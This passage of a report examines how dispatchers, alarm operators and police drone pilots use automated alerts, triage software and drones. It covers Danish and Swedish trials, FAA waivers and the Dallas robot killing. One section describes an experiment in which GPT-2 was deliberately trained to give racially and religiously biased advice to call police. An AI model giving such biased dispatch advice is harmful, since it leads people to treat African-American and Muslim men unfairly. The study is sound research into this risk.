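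Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Most seem to have recognised the arrest by questioning the caller, about as quickly as they would have without the alert.

False alerts are the most obvious reason to distrust the software. Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown, 2,122 (82 per cent) were false. But Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each would have seen only around 40 alerts in 16 months, or one every 12 days, while an operator at an alarm centre may see more in an hour. Dispatchers had plenty of time to recover between alerts, so if false alerts were the problem, it was probably because dispatchers remembered that most had been wrong. Research on drivers gives mixed support for this idea. Some of the simulator studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory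 hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warning systems with many false alarms, while others found that they complied about as often.

Amann and colleagues suggest another reason, that the alert did not show which words had triggered it or how confident the software was, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a good alert from a bad one. Zicari and colleagues add that dispatchers had helped design the alert and may have preferred one that put little pressure on them. Blomberg and colleagues regretted not training the staff more. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

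A service could require dispatchers to act on every alert. If they had done so in the trial, including on the alerts that were hidden from them, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. That is only 2.7 per cent more emergency dispatches, and a conscious patient who is given chest compressions by mistake will soon object. Zicari and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the patient whether a death follows from a machine's mistake or from a dispatcher overruling a correct alert. The argument for compulsory compliance is strong for cardiac arrest, because a false alert does little harm and a missed arrest is usually fatal. It would be much weaker for software that recommends sending armed police.

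### What a blank screen means

Copenhagen put the software into daily use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial was published. Lee and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the software's errors, in which it recognised 84.5 per cent of cardiac arrests. The cases it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. A dying patient may gasp, which a bystander can easily mistake for normal breathing.

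Corti had trained the software only on Danish calls. Zicari and colleagues report that it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect, and when they were not beside the patient. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so they could follow calls that the software could not.

A missing alert could therefore mean that the software had detected no sign of an arrest, that it could not process the caller's speech, or that the server was down, as it was for a quarter of the calls during the trial. Dispatchers had no way to tell which. A small status light showing when the software was not working, or was having difficulty processing the language, would have cost very little.

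The software does not explain its alerts, and this also matters legally and morally. The dispatcher remains responsible for the call throughout and must be able to justify ignoring an alert that turns out to be right, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for the alert.

### Sweden: dispatchers who took the advice

Dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland behaved quite differently. Spangler and colleagues studied moments when one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the software marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

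The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 and covered 1,245 such situations. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs the crews later measured as worst, or if the patients tied.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
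| By the software every time (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers picked the software's first choice 80.9 per cent of the time when they could see it and 54.0 per cent when they could not. The advice clearly changed their decisions, but whether it helped patients is less certain, because the gain in correct decisions was only just significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that the random procedure for filling in missing data could determine whether the result was significant. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to include it in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when no advice appeared. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

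Several differences may explain why Swedish dispatchers followed the software and Danish ones mostly did not. The Swedes asked for the advice, while the Danes received it in the middle of a conversation. The Swedish software always addressed the decision the dispatcher was making, so it could not raise a false alarm. Without it, the Swedish dispatchers chose only slightly better than chance, so they may have welcomed a reason to prefer one patient.

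But the dispatchers did not adjust their trust to the quality of the advice. The mark was red when the software's confidence was high and orange when it was low. Red choices were correct 78.5 per cent of the time and orange ones 67.4 per cent, but dispatchers followed both about equally often, at 82 and 80 per cent. A laboratory experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found that showing the machine's confidence case by case did not help, while explaining simple features of the algorithm beforehand did.

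### Telling people what to do or describing a risk

The software in both trials was designed to give good advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave people bad advice. Their online experiment included 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

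Each summary described the man, at random, as white or African-American, and either identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion. One group decided without advice. The other four received advice from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias.

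They also varied the wording. Some people saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag stating that the model had marked the call for risk of violence, or no flag if it had not. The same model output produced both the flag and the instruction to call the police.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. They compare African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference. At a ratio of 1.54, people who would call the police for 30 per cent of white men would call them for about 40 per cent of African-American men in the same situation.

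| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Lay people: African-American | Lay people: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions were statistically significant. People who showed no bias on their own made biased decisions when they received biased instructions from the model, and clinical training did not prevent this. When the same model only flagged a risk, its bias did not affect their decisions.

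The wording of the advice changed how often people followed it. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8 and lay people's by 3.8, while a biased flag had no measurable effect on either group. The evidence that flags remove the unfairness is weaker, because Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately. The confidence intervals for biased instructions and biased flags overlap in three of the four comparisons and are clearly separate only for lay people judging Muslim men.

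Flags also have a drawback, because lay people ignored the unbiased ones too. The flag may have protected them from bad advice only because it had no influence. Clinicians did better, as an unbiased flag raised their odds of calling the police by 57 per cent, while they disregarded the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often.

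The experiment left out much of a real call. No caller was shouting, no queue was growing, and a wrong choice harmed no one. The summaries also stated the man's race outright, which may have put participants on guard against prejudice. If a name or an accent had suggested his race instead, they might have shown bias even without the machine's advice.

When a wrong action could hurt someone, the results favour screens that describe what the software found over screens that tell the operator what to do. At the warehouse, "person beside roller door, facing away" leaves the operator more to decide than "call police". Of the four stages, the description automates the analysis and leaves the choice of action to her. An instruction makes more sense for something like chest compressions, where hesitation is the greater danger.

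Rewording machine advice as a description is not enough if a rule still makes it an instruction. ShotSpotter's "gunfire" label is only a description, but Chicago's police order required an immediate dispatch whenever it appeared. A "risk of violence" flag would work the same way if a supervisor expected the police to attend every flagged call.

### Language models are still in rehearsal

Newer systems have not yet gone through trials like these. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, the Danish and the Swedish one. Eleven of the 18 studies in their review built a model and tested it on past data from the same setting, but none of them tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

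Language models were the main technology in only two of the studies, and neither involved real patients. In one, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on 76.5 per cent of decisions about which ambulance request should come first. Agreement rose to 93.8 per cent where the paramedics were unanimous, but those are the decisions where a dispatcher would need the least help. In the other study, language models played both dispatcher and caller, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91 per cent of the simulated cases. Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably score higher. But the Copenhagen software also scored well before its trial, and a better score would not show what dispatchers do with the advice.

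### From the ambulance desk to the alarm desk

None of these experiments involved people who watch cameras or handle burglar alarms. The closest evidence comes from laboratory studies of face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people did better with help from an accurate algorithm, but still worse than the algorithm alone. They overturned some of its correct answers and failed to correct some of its errors. The Swedish dispatchers' overrides similarly lowered the share of correct decisions from 72 to 68 per cent.

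Laboratory results may exaggerate how readily professionals follow a machine. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The Copenhagen trial fits this pattern, though Sweden's dispatchers, who were also professionals, followed the software four times out of five.

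Security staff also work with less information than medical dispatchers. A dispatcher who doubts an alert can get new evidence by asking whether the patient is breathing. Omnilert's reviewers had only the picture the software had flagged, and ShotSpotter's have only the sound. Security alerts are also wrong more often. In Copenhagen nearly one alert in five was a real cardiac arrest, while at Baltimore County's schools fewer than one in a hundred required the police. School safety staff may give alerts even less weight than the Danish dispatchers did.

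The percentages from these trials therefore cannot predict how an alarm operator will behave, but an alarm company could copy the method. It could show the software's verdict on a random half of clips, hide it on the rest, and compare the operators' decisions with what guards found at the site. However, real intruders are rare. The Copenhagen researchers calculated that they needed 712 confirmed cardiac arrests, but 16 months of calls from a region of 1.8 million people gave them only 654 usable ones. The invented company with 100 intruders a year would need about seven years to collect that many. It could get an answer sooner by adding staged break-ins to the queue, provided the operators could not tell which were staged.

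## Police drones launched from a control room

Drones let police control rooms see the scene of an emergency, which the people who review gunshot recordings and answer ambulance calls cannot do. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police keep drones at fixed points around a city and fly one to an emergency call, where it usually arrives before the patrol car. Someone in the control room watches the video and tells the officers what to expect, or sometimes tells them not to come.

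Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from a control room in 2018. They were among the first in the United States to do so and have since flown more than 25,000 missions, according to Fernández's *Called 911?*. Early programmes needed a lot of people. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* describes rooftop crews, observers who kept the aircraft in sight, and pilots who steered by hand. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes a trained officer who sends the drone and a remote pilot who passes on what its camera shows.

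Brookhaven, Georgia, still stations its police drone pilots on rooftops. A 911 operator who thinks a drone would help asks a pilot at one of two launch sites to send one, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a research centre funded by the US Justice Department. Other forces have replaced the rooftop crew with a dock, a weatherproof box that stores, charges and launches a drone with nobody nearby.

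In 2023, Las Vegas police put an officer and a civilian drone pilot in a vehicle and had them guess where the next serious call would come from. If the call was more than five or ten minutes' drive away, they usually arrived too late to help. In January 2026 the force opened a drone operations centre. It now has 38 docked drones at 12 sites, covering about 130 square miles, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a set of slides by Saggiomo, the lieutenant in charge.

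### One flight, from the call to the landing

Suppose a shopkeeper in Las Vegas calls 911 about a man shouting at customers outside. The call appears on the drone pilots' screens as the call-taker types. In *Inside LVMPD’s Multi-drone DFR Operations*, a webinar by the force's drone maker, Skydio, lead pilot Joseph Russie says he watches three feeds of calls because one is sometimes faster than the others. He often launches before the dispatcher has announced the call over the radio.

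Someone must first decide whether a call warrants a drone. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* reports that Dallas pilots send drones to nearly every car crash within range and use experience and intuition to decide on other calls. In Orlando, software detects words about gunfire or burglary in live calls and alerts staff, who decide whether to launch.

The pilot selects the call and confirms the launch. The software has already filled in the address. The dock opens, and the drone is in the air in under 16 seconds, according to Skydio's *The command center for Drone as First Responder*. A program called Pathfinder plans a route around buildings, high ground and restricted airspace. The drone also receives the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast, so it can warn the pilot about nearby traffic.

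When the drone reaches the shop, the pilot looks for the man and describes the scene to officers by radio. Supervisors can watch the live video on a phone. In Miami Beach, one person flies the drone and watches the video while another talks to the officers. Software can also keep a chosen person or car in view, though Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, says it tracks no better than a novice or intermediate pilot.

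When the call ends or the battery runs low, the pilot orders the drone home, and it flies back and lands in its dock by itself. When Skydio introduced its current dock, the drone could not get back inside on about one flight in 100 and might have to land elsewhere. Bry says the figure is now one in 1,000. At Las Vegas's rate of 2,000 flights a month, that still means about two such failures a month.

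| Step | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Call arrives | Shows it on a map | Call-taker questions the caller |
| Selection | Flags keywords in some centres | Pilot or 911 operator chooses the call |
| Launch | Opens the dock and takes off | Pilot confirms |
| Flight out | Plans the route and avoids obstacles | Pilot watches for other aircraft |
| At the scene | Holds position, or follows a person or car | Pilot aims the camera, interprets the picture and talks to officers |
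| Return | Flies home and lands | Pilot gives the order and keeps an eye on it |
| Record | Logs the flight | Pilot writes a report |

The launch is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the machine waits for approval. The drone flies itself and gathers much of the information automatically, but a person still does nearly all the analysis.

### Launches without a click

Manufacturers describe more automation than police departments do. Skydio has announced that its software can "automatically initiate" launches on gunshot alerts, although on its product page the company tells the operator to confirm each one. SoundThinking (2025) advertises a drone that launches automatically when a ShotSpotter alert arrives, and Motorola Solutions offers the same for high-priority 911 calls.

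Police in Omaha and Las Vegas link drones to gunshot alerts, but a person still clicks to launch the drone. In Omaha, the alert appears on a dashboard and a pilot launches the drone about 20 seconds later, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*. In Las Vegas, the alert appears as a marker on the pilots' map.

In a trial, Miami Beach has gone further by letting a drone respond without anyone in the control room flying it. When an officer asks for backup at a traffic stop, the officer's body camera sends its location and the drone can set off. A person still makes the decision, but it is the officer asking for help rather than the person who would normally launch the drone.

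The clearest example of a drone launch that doesn't need a police employee's decision is in Montevideo. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the software firm FlytBase and Uruguay's interior ministry have announced a system in which a ShotSpotter alert can send a drone automatically. The announcement describes what the system can do, which is weaker evidence than a log of completed flights. If the system works as described, the last person to make a judgement before take-off may be ShotSpotter's sound reviewer.

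Launching the drone automatically, instead of waiting for someone to click, would save perhaps 20 seconds. It would remove very little judgement where police already have to respond to every gunshot alert. Sending a drone needlessly is also less dangerous than needlessly sending officers who expect a gunman. But if alerts elsewhere are as hard to confirm as those in New York and Chicago, most automatic flights would find nothing, and the drone would be unavailable for other calls during those flights.

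### The person in the control room is still a pilot

American law treats a drone as an aircraft and the person controlling it as its pilot, even if that person is in an office across the city. Police can fly drones under either of two sets of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. Part 107 covers small commercial and government drones, and normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Part 91, the general rules of flight, covers government aircraft and requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA points out in its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) that a drone pilot cannot do this from the ground.

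Police therefore apply for a waiver, which excuses them from a particular rule if they take other precautions. About 87 per cent of applicants choose to stay low, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. Outside controlled airspace, they may fly up to 200 feet, or up to 100 feet above a building or tree within 100 feet of the drone, but never above 400 feet. The drone must carry a flashing light and a receiver for other aircraft's position signals. The other 13 per cent use radar, cameras or microphones that can also detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, so they can fly more freely at up to 400 feet.

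These waivers last four years and do not require observers. The FAA simplified the process in April 2025, and most decisions now take a week, whereas they often took months before. It issued more than 950 waivers to drone operators in the first eight months, according to its *Drone Debrief*.

The duty to avoid other aircraft applies however far the drone is from its pilot. The FAA's *91.113 Waiver Guide*, which covered an earlier type of police waiver, placed that duty "solely" on the pilot in command. So Pathfinder may choose the route, but the pilot is still responsible for keeping clear of a helicopter. This is reasonable if the pilot has time to watch the flight and can take over, but much harsher if the department has also told the pilot to watch three other drones.

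Training varies too. The Part 107 certificate requires a written test but no flying lessons. Miami Beach adds at least 80 hours of training, and Las Vegas gives its pilots 19 weeks, much of it on police work.

To protect people on the ground, the FAA also requires drones that fly over people to belong to an approved category or meet other safety requirements, except in a life-threatening emergency. Most police drones need a parachute to comply. The FAA reminds police that not every call is such an emergency, so the exception may not cover the disputes and minor crashes to which police often send drones.

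Part 107 forbids one pilot from flying several drones at once without a waiver, which is harder to get. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that officials review each police application separately and typically limit each pilot to about four drones. The applicant has to show that the extra drones will not make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. John Meehan of the FAA complained that departments often cite safety when asking for waivers that shift risk from officers to bystanders.

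The FAA wants to replace much of this case-by-case work with a general rule, Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. The proposal would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight if operators and equipment met set standards. Its most disputed clause, which Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains, would give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except around airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters said this would confuse pilots because the rule would change from place to place.

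Day, a public-safety writer for the trade site Autonomy Global, argued that the draft rule would end the Part 107 waivers on which police departments such as Fort Wayne's have built their programmes, and impose costs those departments could not afford. Departments have reason to take the draft seriously, because a senior transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final rule would closely resemble what the public had already seen.

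The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held it since 10 July, and the legal deadline is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Police still fly drones under waivers.

### How many drones one person can supervise

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots one person can handle. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must then spend on it before it can work alone again.

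fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others. The formula gives the number of other robots the person can attend to in that time, plus 1 for the first robot.

In an invented example, a drone needs 20 seconds of a pilot's attention at launch and then flies by itself for two minutes. Its fan-out is (120 ÷ 20) + 1 = 7. If the same drone is above a house where an armed man may run out of the back door, the pilot can look away for perhaps five seconds after every 20 seconds of watching. The fan-out falls to (5 ÷ 20) + 1 = 1.25, which in practice means one drone. Better navigation raises the fan-out in the first case but not in the second, because the pilot still has to watch the house.

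Averaging over the whole flight hides this. If a 12-minute flight needs three minutes of attention, its fan-out is (9 ÷ 3) + 1 = 4, the same as the FAA's usual limit. But the three minutes do not come at convenient times. Suppose one pilot has four drones up, and each needs attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others:

chance that at least two need it at once = 1 − 0.75^4 − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75^3 ≈ 0.26

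If the calls are harder and each drone needs attention half the time, the chance rises to 69 per cent. Emergencies are also not independent, since heavy rain causes crashes all over a city and one gunman may prompt calls from several streets. If three drones reach their scenes at the same time and each needs two uninterrupted minutes of attention, the officers on the third call wait four minutes for news. Brandon Karr, who started the drone programme in Pearland, Texas, says drones arrive three to six minutes before patrol cars, so the delay could use up most or all of that lead.

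Russie does not try to work several emergencies at once. He told the webinar that nobody can watch four scenes and give four sets of updates. Each of the city's 12 police areas also has its own radio channel, so a pilot with drones over two areas may have to talk on two channels. He mostly uses a second drone to relieve one with a low battery, launching it early so that a camera is always on the scene. He may send a drone to a new call while the last one flies itself home. In a car chase he can put three drones at different junctions, but he finds that controlling them all takes his eyes off the target, so he prefers to hand some to other pilots.

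This is a modest use of the technology compared with Skydio's sales argument. The company simulated about 500,000 calls around Las Vegas:

| Docks | Calls a drone could reach within two minutes |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3% |
| 44 | 11.2% |
| 168 | 64% |

Bry argues that one pilot per drone might work with 15 docks, would be difficult with 44 and would be absurd with 168. "You'd have a gymnasium full of people flying drones," he told a conference of police crime centres. He said more than 100 agencies now have permission for one pilot to fly several drones.

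The gymnasium is a poor comparison, because a drone on its charger needs no pilot. What matters is how many are in the air. Las Vegas police made 10,564 flights in 2025, lasting 2,496 hours in total, or about 14.2 minutes each. If they fly 100 times in a 16-hour day, the average number in the air is:

100 × 14.2 ÷ 960 ≈ 1.5

A network of 168 docks would need far fewer than 168 pilots. If Skydio's 500,000 calls covered one year, and a drone went to every call it could reach within two minutes, an average of about nine drones would be flying at any one time.

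But in Las Vegas, the average number of drones in the air is a poor guide to the workload. The operations centre usually has four people on shift, more than twice that average on a busy day, yet Russie says they are short-staffed and miss many calls. They also have to watch the queue and write a report on every flight, and the calls come in bunches. A department should therefore base its number of pilots on its busiest hours, and decide in advance which scene a pilot will leave when two need watching.

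### What the departments have counted

The departments' own results vary widely.

| Programme | Drone arrived first | Calls where officers were not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth, two-month pilot | 76 of 162 (47%) | 11 of 162 (7%) |
| Las Vegas, part of 2026 | about 70% | over 490 of some 6,000 (8%) |
| Cincinnati | no figure | 21% |
| Pearland | by 3 to 6 minutes | 24–25% |
| Lakewood, 22 weeks | 80% | 41% of some 1,200 |

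The Fort Worth numbers come from *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities* (Tom's Hardware), the Cincinnati numbers from *The hidden return on DFR* (Police1), and the Lakewood numbers from a testimonial on Skydio's website. The Las Vegas percentage is valid only if both counts cover the same months.

The last column mixes different outcomes. Fort Worth counted calls that its drone cleared without any officer. Kristen Cosgrove, the Cincinnati police chief of staff, said that "a field officer was disregarded" 21 per cent of the time, which could include calls where one officer turned back and another carried on. The figures also depend on which calls get a drone, since a department that sends drones to old complaints about trespassers will clear a larger share of calls than one that sends them to shootings.

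Reported arrival times depend on when timing starts. Chula Vista reports an average of about 97 seconds and Fort Worth 112. St. Louis police say their drones can arrive within 70 seconds of a call being dispatched. Launching while the caller is still talking can reduce that figure even if the drone flies no faster, and Bry says some drones have arrived before the dispatcher announced the call. Measuring from the caller's first ring would be fairer.

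Even the share of calls where the drone arrives first depends on which calls are counted. Russie thinks his force's figure of 70 per cent is too low, because it includes searches where officers were already present and had asked for a drone. When the drone and patrol set out together, he says, the drone always arrives first.

A drone that arrives before the officers can change what they do. In Dallas, a caller reported a man waving a gun in the street. A pilot saw that he was holding a phone, and the approaching officers turned off their sirens. The potential benefit is large, and a check like this might have helped the boy with the crisps at Kenwood. But a pilot 200 feet up could also mistake a small pistol for a phone, and the officers would then approach an armed man less carefully than if no drone had come.

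Brookhaven police estimate that a drone response costs about a tenth as much as sending an officer and a car. If drones go to every call in addition to patrol cars, the savings from cancelled car journeys exceed the cost of the flights only when drones clear more than one call in ten. On that rough test, Cincinnati would save money if each of its cases avoided a full patrol response. Las Vegas and Fort Worth would need some other benefit to justify the cost.

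All these results come from police departments or former officers, and those from Cincinnati, Las Vegas and Lakewood were made public through events or pages that Skydio sponsored or hosted. The results also lack a comparison group. Pilots choose calls where they expect a drone to help, so good results may reflect which calls they chose. CJTTEC recommends recording the use of force with and without a drone, which would be much more informative than arrival times. Las Vegas has more calls than pilots, so it could go further. When two equally urgent calls come in and only one pilot is free, the department could choose between them at random and later compare injuries, arrests, use of force and repeat calls.

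### When the drone sees nobody

Cancelling an officer's visit is the most consequential decision in these programmes, because no officer then checks in person what the drone showed. In Las Vegas, most of the calls that drones clear are low-priority complaints about trespassing or disturbances, many of them about homeless people. For example, Russie's team may fly a drone to a shop where someone was shouting an hour earlier and look around. If the person has gone, the pilot tells the patrol supervisor. A dispatcher may then ring the caller to ask whether to cancel the visit, or the supervisor may cancel it without asking.

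Drones save officers pointless journeys and keep armed police away from someone who has calmed down. During a shooting that became a siege in central Las Vegas, more than 40 other calls were waiting. Russie checked the older ones by drone while his colleagues covered the rest of the city. Everyone he looked for had gone, and the officers stayed at the siege.

A camera, though, can only rule out things it could have seen. Cosgrove's examples from Cincinnati include crashed cars that have driven away, a road obstruction that somebody has removed, and silent 911 calls. An empty road is good evidence that nothing is blocking it, but a quiet house after a silent call is very weak evidence of safety, because the caller may be indoors with someone who will not let her speak.

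An invented example shows how statistics can hide this difference. Police receive 1,000 reports of obstructions. In 500 cases the obstruction is still there, and the drone spots 98 per cent of these. Police also receive 1,000 silent calls, of which 20 are real emergencies indoors, and the drone notices something wrong at 10 per cent of these emergencies. To keep the example simple, the drone raises no false alarms.

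| | Obstructions | Silent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 500 | 20 |
| Drone detects | 490 | 2 |
| Calls cleared | 510 | 998 |
| Wrongly cleared | 10 (2.0%) | 18 (1.8%) |

The drone missed 2 per cent of the obstructions but 90 per cent of the people in danger behind silent calls. A manager who looked only at the share of wrong clearances would still rate the silent calls as slightly safer to clear. Another driver will soon report a missed obstruction, but a person trapped indoors may be unable to ring again.

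Trees, roofs and parked lorries create the same problem outdoors. Russie described suspects hiding under trees or a patio roof, where the drone's camera could show the exits but not the suspects. An injured person there would be just as hard to find.

Orlando has a more cautious method for uncertain reports of gunfire. If the drone's video shows no activity, supervisors can send fewer officers and have them drive less urgently, but someone still goes to check. This avoids much of the danger, which often comes from police cars rushing in from across the city.

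Ringing the caller back is the best safeguard before fully cancelling a response, since the caller may know something the camera cannot show. Russie described telling callers that police were busy and the person seemed to have left, then asking whether they still wanted help. They usually said no. A neutral question, such as "Has anything changed since you called?", would be a better test. With silent calls, ringing back may alert an attacker, so an officer should still go.

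Aviation law holds the pilot responsible for a collision, but it does not settle who should be responsible when an officer's response is wrongly cancelled. In Las Vegas, the supervisor or the caller makes the final decision, but both rely on the pilot's description of what the drone's camera shows. If the department had approved using drones to clear that type of call, it would be unfair to blame the pilot alone for missing someone under a roof. The department chose the policy and benefits from the officer hours saved, so it should be responsible for the policy's predictable mistakes.

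To look for those mistakes, supervisors could also send an officer to a random one in 20 of the calls they were about to cancel, and check every cancelled address for another emergency call within a day. With 490 cleared calls, the first check would mean only about 25 visits, too few to find a rare error reliably. The second would take almost no work and would cover every call.

### Cameras that arrive with the call

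The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objects that drones will watch some neighbourhoods more than others simply because residents there make more 911 calls. Thubron reports in *Police drones will respond to emergencies before officers in Detroit area* that the group is also concerned that drones film everyone in their path, and that police may use them against homeless people or for minor offences that would not otherwise justify a visit.

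Supporters and critics of police drones can both cite the calls that Las Vegas clears by drone. A drone may spare a homeless man a police visit, but it may also film a man whom no officer would have had time to visit.

The choice of dock sites can reinforce the imbalance. Brookhaven chose its two launch sites using maps of residents' calls and of incidents that officers initiated. The two patterns matched, which the department took as support for its choice. But officers initiate more incidents where they already patrol, so the second map partly reflects earlier police decisions about where to patrol. In Asheville, North Carolina, businesses host docks on their roofs in return for security benefits and access to aerial data. This gives companies with suitable roofs influence over the network that nearby residents lack.

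Departments have answered with rules about when drones may fly and what they may record:

- Knoxville bans random patrols, has no face or number-plate recognition on its drones, and deletes ordinary video after 15 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville*.
- Fort Worth points the camera at the horizon until the drone reaches the scene.
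- Chula Vista, Brookhaven and Montgomery County, Maryland, publish their flights and forbid weapons on drones.
- At least 18 states require a warrant for police surveillance by drone, usually with exceptions for emergencies.

Fort Worth's camera rule most directly addresses the complaint about filming people along the route. A ban on random patrols restricts flights less than it seems to, because a department can widen the list of calls that justify one. Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, sends drones after suspected shoplifters, and its sheriff says the scheme cut candle losses at one shop by 30 per cent. The NYPD's policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), lists crowd monitoring among the uses of its drones.

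A drone without face recognition can still send video to a police department that uses it elsewhere. Saggiomo's slides list face recognition among the tools of the Las Vegas police intelligence centre, though they do not link it to the drones. A rule covering the video wherever police store or analyse it would protect people better than one covering only the drone.

Deleting footage after fifteen days helps protect the privacy of passers-by, but a family may need longer to learn that police cancelled a call and to ask for the recording. Chula Vista keeps ordinary footage for 90 days and Brookhaven for about 180. A department could delete most video quickly and keep only the footage that led it to cancel a visit, with strict limits on who may view it.

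Some cities have refused the drones. Berkeley, California, rejected a $2 million package from Flock, a company that sells number-plate cameras and drone systems. Bridgeport, Connecticut, turned down a $500,000 lease for two drones. Common reasons for refusal were privacy and fear that federal authorities would get the data without a warrant. Flock says it does not work with the federal immigration agency. Rules on flight paths cannot settle the dispute over what happens to the data after a flight.

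### One company's software from the call to the evidence

Axon, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras, also sells software for viewing live cameras and storing evidence. Skydio has connected its drones to all of these. Skydio advertises that an officer can request a drone by pressing a button on an Axon camera. Alerts in Axon's live-camera software appear in the drone pilot's queue as pending calls, and Skydio says one click will send a drone to them. After the flight, the video can go straight into Axon's evidence store. Flock has built a similar system by buying Aerodome, whose drone software can link flights to Flock's number-plate alerts.

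These connections save time and prevent copying errors. Redmond, Washington, uses drones from two makers and has to run separate control software for each, and its staff find that the controls differ slightly. But a department that connects all its systems will find it harder to replace one of them, and a fault in a shared system could affect the alert, the flight and the record of both.

The department may also come to rely on its suppliers' records to judge their products. Skydio's public dashboard always shows the date and time of a flight, but each agency decides how much to publish about the location and the incident. Flight paths and arrival times won't show that someone was lying injured indoors. To find such cases, the department needs to link its flight logs to later 911 calls and hospital reports, so it should secure the right to export those logs before signing the contract.

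## Robots that use force from a distance: Dallas, San Francisco and the Florida school drones

Police departments that send drones to emergencies mostly use them to observe, and several forbid arming them. But in 2016, two years before Chula Vista began launching drones from a control room, Dallas police became the first American force to kill someone with a robot. On 7 July, Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on officers at a protest march and killed five of them. Police cornered him on the second floor of a community college. After hours of negotiation, they drove a bomb-disposal robot towards him with a pound of explosive on its arm and detonated the explosive.

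### Dallas: four hours of talk and a twenty-minute plan

The police negotiator, Larry Gordon, spoke to Johnson from about 30 feet away, with drywall between them. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, Gordon recalls talking for four hours, though early reports gave two. He offered Johnson a chance to tell his story to television crews. Johnson replied that the talking was over, and the police chief, David Brown, then decided to send the robot.

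Brown had asked his SWAT team for a plan that would keep other officers out of the line of fire. They improvised one in 15 or 20 minutes, he said in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). He ruled out a sniper shot because it would have exposed more officers, according to Voice Media Group. He also feared that if police waited, Johnson "would charge us and take out many more", according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). Johnson had also claimed he had planted explosives.

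The bomb had risks too. Ed Obayashi, a police officer and lawyer who advises police departments on the use of force, told the Los Angeles Times (*Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman*, 2016) that nobody could be sure how large the blast would be or whether shrapnel would hit officers. He assumed that the team had practised, because nobody would "just improvise" something so risky, but by Brown's account the team did improvise.

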